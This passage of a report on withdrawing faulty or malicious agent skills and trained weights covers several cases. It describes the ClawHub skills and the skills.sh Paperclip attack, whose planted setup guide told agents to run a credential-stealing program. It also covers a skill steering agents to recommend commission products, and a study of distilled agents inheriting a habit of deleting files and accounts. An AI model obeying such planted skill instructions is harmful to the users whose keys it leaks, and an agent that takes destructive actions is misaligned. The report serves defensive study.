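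Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that these checks had missed. Two of them used the same "install this first" trick as ClawHavoc. Another contained 22 MB of padding, which made one of its files too large for many scanners. A different security company had described that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

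Koi and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against malicious skills, so they have an interest in making the problem look large. But both published the names of malicious skills and hashes of malicious files, which other researchers can check.

### What a takedown does to installed copies

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a skill, any of which makes it unavailable for public installation. A hold is a withdrawal in the registry, and ClawHub can lift it if the skill turns out to be harmless.

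The OpenClaw client, which runs on the user's machine, also checks most ClawHub skills before installing or updating them and refuses malicious or blocked releases, according to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*. Skills from official publishers bypass this check. Users can run a `verify` command to get ClawHub's verdict on an installed version, and they can uninstall the skill with a separate program.

The documentation doesn't mention ClawHub notifying people who already have a blocked skill or disabling their copies. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines the label "Malicious" as "Do not install", which doesn't help people who have already installed the skill. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure when a failure of the platform lets malicious content reach users, but those users may never see it.

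Even if the publisher releases a clean version, updating may not replace installed copies. According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, updates skip any skill the user has pinned to its current version. By default, they also leave a skill unchanged if its files don't match a known version. This protects users' own changes, but someone who corrected a spelling mistake in a malicious skill would also keep its malicious instructions.

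The table shows what the documented features would leave in place after ClawHub blocks a skill.

| Copy | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| the public listing | ClawHub refuses new installations |
| an ordinary installed copy | it stays until the user uninstalls it |
| a pinned or edited copy | it stays, and ordinary updates don't replace it |
| a copy installed from Git or a local folder | it stays, and OpenClaw's update command doesn't cover it |
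| a copy in a user's personal library | it stays, and sessions that have already selected it keep it even if the user removes it from the library |
| code pasted into another project, like k1 | it stays, and neither ClawHub nor the client knows about it |

OpenClaw's agents also write skills for themselves, using a feature called Skill Workshop. Its change log shows whether an agent, a review, a curator or a user made each change, and identifies the saved version. Archiving one of these skills hides it from its agent, but someone can restore it later. An operator could use the log to find every skill an agent changed, but the command reference doesn't mention a skill's parents or copies.

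### Installs, downloads and active copies

ClawHub can't notify everyone who has a skill, because it has no complete record of who installed it. The command-line program reports an installation only if the user is logged in and hasn't turned reporting off, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*.

ClawHub calculates a "current" install count from these reports. OpenClaw defines it as the number of users who have reported an install and haven't deleted their reporting data, so it doesn't measure how many copies are in use. OpenClaw also says that uninstalling a skill doesn't lower the count, but the command-line reference describes a report that `uninstall` sends so that the count can fall.

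Suppose 1,000 people install a skill and 600 of them report the install. Later, 200 of those 600 and 100 of the others uninstall it, which leaves 700 installed copies. The count would be 600 by the first description and 400 by the second. Neither count includes copies that users passed on to colleagues or shows whether any agent still loads the skill.

Install numbers were even harder to interpret in an attack on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes how an attacker cloned the skills of a popular AI tool called Paperclip and later altered them to steal passwords and access keys:

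| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | the attacker copies Paperclip's public repository into an organisation with a similar name |
| 5 July | the copied skills, still unchanged, begin to collect installs on skills.sh |
| 11 July | the attacker adds a setup guide that tells agents to download and run a program that steals credentials |
| 30 July | the attacker adds another way to start that program |
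| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

Anyone who reviewed the skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. Even after 11 July, the main files described legitimate tasks and sent agents to the setup guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. The malicious version stayed available for 22 days. In the same month, researchers spotted two malicious Python packages from the same attacker within two hours of publication.

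By 2 August, the install counters for this family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called these "downloads". There were certainly fewer than 1.7 million victims, because one person can install a skill several times and the total combines several related skills, some with counters near 300,000. A small part of the total also came from before the attack, since six of the skills already had a combined count of 46,600 on 11 July.

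Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The number of active installations (copies an agent could still load) is also unknown. Zenity warns that the instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines. TechRadar points out that people who installed the skills therefore have to remove them by hand.

### Exact hashes and hashes of parts

An operator without a complete list of holders has to search for copies and needs a way to recognise them. The simplest way is to compare content hashes of the whole item. Suppose `fetch_rates` waits 30 seconds for the website to reply, and the colleague who made k1 later increases the wait to 60 seconds. The hashes below are invented.

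| File | Line that sets the wait | Content hash |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_rates` | `timeout = 30` | 7be2… |
| k1 on the day of copying | `timeout = 30` | 7be2… |
| k1 after the change | `timeout = 60` | e41c… |

Only one byte has changed, from 3 to 6, but the new hash has no visible relation to the old one. The changed copy still swaps the currencies, but a search for 7be2… won't find it. An attacker can deliberately evade the search by adding a space. However, exact hashes almost never produce a false match.

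The hash of a whole skill can change even when nobody edits the instructions. The archive that ClawHub sends to VirusTotal includes a file with the publisher's details and the version history, so the same skill uploaded from another account should have a different hash. Some installed skills also contain an automatically generated description, which changes the folder's fingerprint, so OpenClaw doesn't reject a skill for that difference alone.

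Hashing each file or function separately avoids some of these problems. If `fetch_rates` consists of five functions and the wait is set in one of them, the other four still match in k1. In the attack on skills.sh, the attacker put identical copies of the setup guide in seven places, so the guide's hash would find them all even though each skill had a different hash as a whole. But the attacker later changed the guide, and Zenity had to list hashes for three versions.

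Matching parts can also flag harmless items. Most of the attacker's repository came from the real Paperclip, so an operator who listed the hash of every file in it would also flag the genuine product. Only the files the attacker added or altered belong on the list. Similarly, `fetch_rates` contains a loop from `retry_download`, and the hash of that loop would match every tool that copied it, including tools unrelated to currencies.

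### Similar code and recorded forks

To find copies with larger changes, a program can measure how much of the code is the same. Suppose `fetch_rates` contains 200 words and symbols. There are 196 overlapping runs of five, and if all of them differ, two programs can be compared using

similarity = runs that appear in both ÷ runs that appear in at least one.

Changing one word affects five runs, and renaming a variable that appears in 12 well-separated places affects 60. The third program in the table is a correct tool of the same length that another agent wrote from the same documentation page. Its number of shared runs is invented.

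| Program compared with `fetch_rates` | Runs in both | Runs in at least one | Similarity | Swaps the currencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 with a different wait | 191 | 201 | 0.95 | yes |
| k1 with a renamed variable | 136 | 256 | 0.53 | yes |
| separate tool from the same documentation | 140 | 252 | 0.56 | no |

A threshold of 0.9 catches only the first copy. Lowering it to 0.5 also catches the renamed copy, but flags the harmless tool too. Any threshold low enough to catch the renamed copy will do this, because the harmless tool is more similar to `fetch_rates` than the renamed copy is. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder before the comparison would reveal the renamed copy, but would probably also make the harmless tool look more similar.

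Even a low error rate produces many false matches in a large registry. Checking the 824 malicious skills that Koi had found by mid-February against the other 9,900 or so on ClawHub takes about 8 million comparisons. If one comparison in 100,000 gave a false match, there would be about 80 false matches. Matching by name is even less precise. Blocking every name that starts with `yahoo-finance` would catch two dozen of the malicious skills on Koi's list, along with any legitimate skill for the same website. An operator should therefore use similarity to choose which skills to inspect, not to block skills automatically.

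A recorded *fork* is much better evidence, because it identifies the original however much the copy has changed. But it exists only if someone copies the skill through a system that records forks. ClawHub's licence lets anyone modify and redistribute a skill without naming its author, so they don't have to leave a record. Installing a skill does write a small file about its origin in the skill's folder. That file should survive if someone copies the whole folder, but not if they paste the instructions into a new one. Agents that pass files directly to each other may not leave a record either.

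Recorded forks can also lead to false matches, since a copy made before a malicious change may be clean. Someone who copied the Paperclip skills from the attacker's repository on 5 July would have received the original, harmless instructions. The operator needs to know which version each person copied, as well as its source.

### What a revocation list in the client can reach

ClawHub could block many installed copies with a *revocation list* of skills that the client refuses to load. Koi offers something similar called Clawdex, a skill that checks new and installed skills against Koi's database. However, Clawdex protects only people who install it, and Koi also found malicious skills disguised as security scanners. A list built into the client would protect even users who had never heard of the problem.

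Such a list could work as follows:

1. ClawHub publishes a signed list containing the hash of each blocked skill and of the harmful files inside it.
2. The client regularly downloads the list.
3. It compares the list with the skills on the user's machine, both when the list changes and when an agent tries to load a skill.
4. It disables any match and tells the user why.

The comparison at loading would be a simpler version of ClosureBound's checks at time of use. ClawHub uses SHA-256 hashes, which are 32 bytes each, so a list of 824 would take up about 26 kilobytes. Each client could therefore keep the whole list and check skills against it locally, so users wouldn't need to reveal what they had installed.

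The client should disable a matching skill but keep its files, in case ClawHub blocked it by mistake or an investigator needs to find out what it did.

This method would find an unchanged copy in any folder that the client searches, even if the user installed it from Git or never logged in. It would also find an edited copy whose harmful file was unchanged. But it wouldn't find k1, which is in another repository, outside the client's skill folders. Other products that read the SKILL.md format wouldn't use the list unless their developers added support for it. An offline client would keep using its last copy of the list, so it would miss any skill ClawHub had blocked since.

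Some skills can also become harmful after installation even if their files don't change. One of the five that Unit 42 found, `money-radar`, presented itself as a financial adviser. Each time an agent used it, the skill fetched a list of products from the publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill's hash, so the client could disable the skill only once ClawHub had blocked it.

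Disabling a skill also doesn't undo what it has already done. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that created scheduled jobs, which kept contacting the attackers' server after the user removed the skill. The credential-stealing program in the Paperclip attack ran separately from the skill and deleted itself afterwards, so a user might find no trace of it in the skill's folder.

Zenity advises treating a computer as compromised if that program ran on it. If nobody can rule out that it ran, Zenity advises replacing any passwords and keys it could have read. It also listed network addresses and leftover files to look for. A revocation list could include the same kind of information for each skill, so that the client can warn users when removing the skill isn't enough.

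## ToolLLaMA: skills trained into model weights

A revocation list works by matching files, but a skill that a model learned through training has no file to match, because it exists only as small changes to the model's weights.

The adapter w1, for instance, was trained on the logs of 1,000 runs, split into examples that each pair what the agent had read so far with what it did next. One example might pair a request to compare two suppliers with a call to `fetch_rates`, and another the tool's output with a price in euros. Training changes the weights so that the logged action becomes more likely in similar situations. After enough examples, an agent can follow a skill without loading it.

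Forty of the runs used `fetch_rates`, so w1 may have learned to call the tool. Revoking the tool makes those calls fail. But w1 may also have learned to put the two currencies in the wrong order, and it can keep making that mistake with rates from any source.

### Separate adapters and merged weights

Suppose one layer of the base model uses a table of numbers W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A LoRA adapter leaves W unchanged and adds two much thinner tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, and the layer then uses

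W + BA.

B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Unloading the adapter restores W exactly, so revoking all of w1 is easy.

Developers can also *merge* an adapter, which means storing the sum as a single new table. Nobody can tell from the new table alone which part came from the adapter, just as nobody can tell whether a 9 came from 4 + 5 or 2 + 7. An operator who kept W can go back to it, but if someone has trained the merged model further, going back discards that training too. Subtracting BA isn't enough then, because the later training started from weights that included it.

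Unloading w1 also loses whatever it learned from the 960 runs that did not use the tool. Removing only the effect of the other 40 is much harder. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each step of training depends on all the steps before it. If run 10 used the faulty tool, the update from run 11 started from weights that run 10 had already changed, and so did every update after that. They knew of no efficient way to measure one example's effect on the final weights. An operator therefore has to return to a copy saved before the model learned from the bad run, or retrain without that run.

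### MemoRepair's test on an adapter

ToolLLaMA is a language model trained on ToolBench's logs to call web services. *MEMOREPAIR* treats the published adapter for ToolLLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version as a skill that an operator has to repair.

The influence graph supplies a *forget set* of training data that the revocation affects and a *reference set* of training data that should still influence the model. For w1, these would be the 40 runs and the other 960. An *unlearning* method then adjusts the weights so that the model stops doing what it learned from the forget set but otherwise behaves as before. MemoRepair's default method, LUNE, does this by fine-tuning on negative examples.

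*Forget-set suppression* measures how far the model has stopped reproducing what it learned from the forget set. A higher percentage is better. The paper gives no formula for it, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than on their own.

| What MemoRepair repaired | Forget-set suppression | Actions still using stale items |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8.7% | 100% |
| stored items only | 12.5% | 0% |
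| weights only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| both | 86.4% | 0% |

An operator has to withdraw c1 and m1 and also repair the adapter, w1. Withdrawing c1 and m1 has almost no effect on w1, and an agent with a repaired adapter will still read the wrong rates in the note, m1, if it stays available. Doing both together took slightly less work than doing them separately (0.74 instead of 0.80 in the paper's units) because they shared some of the test runs.

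Even withdrawing every stored copy may not be enough if an agent can look the information up elsewhere. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) calls this *tool-mediated recovery*. It proposes adding a second stage of training that penalises the agent for using tools to find the forgotten content and rewards normal tool use on other questions.

*MEMOREPAIR* also compares LUNE with other ways of repairing the weights. The table shows five of the eight methods it tested. *Retained utility* measures how well the model still does what it should, and the last column gives the computing time relative to LUNE.

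| Method | Forget-set suppression | Retained utility | Repairs that passed MemoRepair's tests | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| NPO | 81.7% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

Full retraining here means training on the reference set alone. The retrained adapter scores 91.8% without ever being trained on the forget set, so that data can't account for the missing 8.2 points. More likely, the base model or the reference set produces some of the same behaviour. LUNE's score of 86.4% therefore doesn't mean that 13.6% of the revoked influence remains, and a score of 91.8% from another method wouldn't show that the method had erased all of it.

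### Why forgotten behaviour can come back

A model can stop showing a behaviour in tests even though the behaviour is still easy to recover from its weights. Researchers check for this with a *relearning attack*, in which they briefly fine-tune the model after unlearning and measure how much of the behaviour returns. *MEMOREPAIR* reports no such test.

Results elsewhere are mostly discouraging. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data can restore knowledge a model had supposedly lost. It concludes that methods that run training in reverse tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

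RMU and NPO, two of the methods in the table above, have done badly in later tests on other models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) used RMU to make a model forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After modest fine-tuning, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose by 27 percentage points. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model treated with NPO quickly regained the forgotten text. The paper's own method resisted recovery for longer, though not as well as retraining.

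*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that further training easily reverses unlearning because unlearning mainly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which are the directions in which the representations vary most. Changes to the minor components last longer, so the paper proposes a method that targets them.

*BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that outperforms the others in its comparisons but still degrades when someone fine-tunes the model on the forget set. This is a weak test of erasure, because a model that had never seen the data would also learn it this way. Asking the model about forgotten material that the attacker didn't train on better shows what remained in the weights.

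*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this and got the most encouraging result. Its method removed facts about five topics, and an attacker then retrained the model on two of them. Out of 60 questions about the other three topics, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. In another of its tests, a model treated with an older method designed to resist relearning saw its score rise to 58%. Unlearning can evidently be made more durable, but a good suppression score doesn't show that it is durable.

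Routine updates can cause relearning even without an attacker. Suppose an operator makes w1 unlearn the 40 runs and then updates it every month with new logs. If some of those logs come from agents that used k1, w1 will learn to swap currencies again, perhaps faster than before. The operator should therefore screen later training data for the fault and test w1 for it after every update. Most of the tests above measure recall of facts, so it isn't clear how quickly a habit such as swapping currencies would return.

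### Retraining only part of a model

Retraining avoids these doubts, and an operator can reduce the computation it takes by preparing for it. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which splits the training data into *shards* and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on the answer. To forget an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

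Suppose the operator had trained w1 as 20 adapters with 50 runs each. If one run turns out to be bad, only one adapter needs retraining, on 49 runs instead of 999. But if the 40 runs that used `fetch_rates` are spread at random, a given shard avoids all of them with a probability of only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The expected number of shards that need retraining is

20(1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 17.4.

If the operator had instead used provenance records to put all 40 runs in one shard, only that shard would need retraining.

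| How the operator stored the runs | Adapters to retrain | Good runs to train on again |
|---|---|---|
| one adapter, no shards | 1 | 960 |
| 20 shards, bad runs spread at random | about 17 | about 830 |
| 20 shards, bad runs all in one | 1 | 10 |

When deletions are spread randomly across shards, sharding saves only about 13% of the work. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the benefit disappears once there are about three times as many deletions as shards, or about 60 deletions here.

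SISA can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard's data into *slices*. It adds one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding the next. If the 10 good runs in the affected shard came first, the operator could load the weights saved after them and wouldn't have to retrain anything.

The operator has to group the runs before knowing which tool will fail. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to ask to delete. For agents, it would be sensible to group the runs that used new and unreviewed tools. However, a run that used three tools can be in only one shard, so grouping by one tool may scatter the runs that used the other two across shards.

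Grouping can also make a good skill less useful. If only one of the 20 adapters was trained on `fetch_rates`, the other 19 can outvote it even when the tool works correctly. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly warn that grouping people's data by how likely they are to request deletion could make predictions less fair.

Smaller shards also reduce accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, while losing less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

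Pretraining the model on other images closed most of this gap. An adapter also starts from a trained model, so w1 might lose little accuracy. But an agent would have to run 20 adapters and combine their proposed actions at every step, which is much harder than counting votes for an image label. Recent work still uses SISA for simpler models. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove whole classes from a neural network for images.

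SISA gives a stronger guarantee than suppression because the retrained model comes from the same range of possible models as one never trained on the deleted data. But the operator must know which data to delete. If the provenance records list only 38 of the 40 runs, the retrained adapters can learn the fault again from the other two.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

In *distillation*, developers train one model, the *student*, on outputs from another, the *teacher*, often because the student is cheaper to run. Suppose someone uses w1 to write 5,000 answers and trains a new adapter, w2, on them. w2 is a descendant of `fetch_rates`, even if none of the answers mentions the tool. A filter could remove any answers with swapped currencies, but w2 might also inherit a fault from answers that look normal.

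Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes showed the same obsession.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect occurs "primarily when teacher and student are from a shared initialization", meaning that their training started from the same weights, those of a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that training on the teacher's outputs pulls such a student towards the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about.

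Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model. They gave small models a preference for an animal, trained students on number sequences from those models, and compared these students with controls whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

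| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| one Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are above chance, but transfer is far stronger when the teacher and student share a base model. However, same-model pairs had no consistent lead when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token instead of its finished text.

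Training on a teacher's probabilities can also pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to turn certain inputs into numbers, and a student then trained on the teacher's probabilities, using data with all signs of this task removed. The student learned the task well enough to beat a simple linear prediction. A second student, trained only on the teacher's text, did worse than always guessing the average. The currency swap is more like this task than like a preference for an animal, so w2 might be safer if its developers trained it only on w1's text.

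But text can also pass on some habits. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts rather than archive or suspend them. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion, and trained a student model on the rest.

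On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. Three training runs with the same set-up gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Part of the effect came from the format of the plans, since a control student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

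The difference remained in tests where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. The student destroyed something in 33.9% of these tests, the control student in 11.2% and the untrained model in 6.4%. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the destructive rate in the ambiguous tasks rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, but one of the three students ended below the starting rate.

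Stricter filtering didn't reduce the transfer. A language model checked 1,200 filtered plans for signs of deletion and found only one plan that showed any, and removing it made no difference. The filter itself may have passed on some information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the remaining tasks could have reflected the biased teacher's habit. This selection effect can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred in larger models where the filter removed little.

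w2 would probably inherit less than these students did. Dang and colleagues trained their teacher entirely on destructive examples, while only 4% of the runs behind w1 used `fetch_rates`. Still, a developer can't rule out inheritance by reading w2's training data. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of both teacher and student, and treating the record of which model taught which as part of an agent's safety information.

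Every generated training example should record which model version wrote it. An operator who revokes w1 can then find w2, withdraw it and train a replacement using a different teacher. This needn't take much compute for small models, since all of Dang and colleagues' experiments together would take about 24 hours on one graphics processor. But if an outsider trained a model on w1's answers, the operator would have no edge leading to that model, as with k1.

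### Legal orders to delete models

Regulators have also had to decide what should happen to models built from data a company should not have used. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled a case against the photo app developer Everalbum. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived users about facial recognition and about keeping photos from deactivated accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models and algorithms it had built from users' photos.

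*FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) reports that the final order, approved on 6 May 2021, covers models developed "in whole or in part" from photos that Everalbum used without permission. A rule with that wording would treat w1 the same whether 40 or all 1,000 of its runs were improper. It would also require deleting the model, so a good suppression score presumably wouldn't satisfy it.

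The law firm Skadden (2021) described the requirement as a first for the FTC. Harvard JOLT, a law journal, contrasts it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion without having to give up models derived from the data.

US policy has since become more cautious about such orders. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing service could produce fake customer reviews (Skadden, *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That order concerned what a product could do rather than improperly held training data, so its cancellation doesn't show whether the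 FTC would still order a company to delete a model. The FTC still acts against companies that deceive consumers about their AI products, and deception was also the basis of the Everalbum case.
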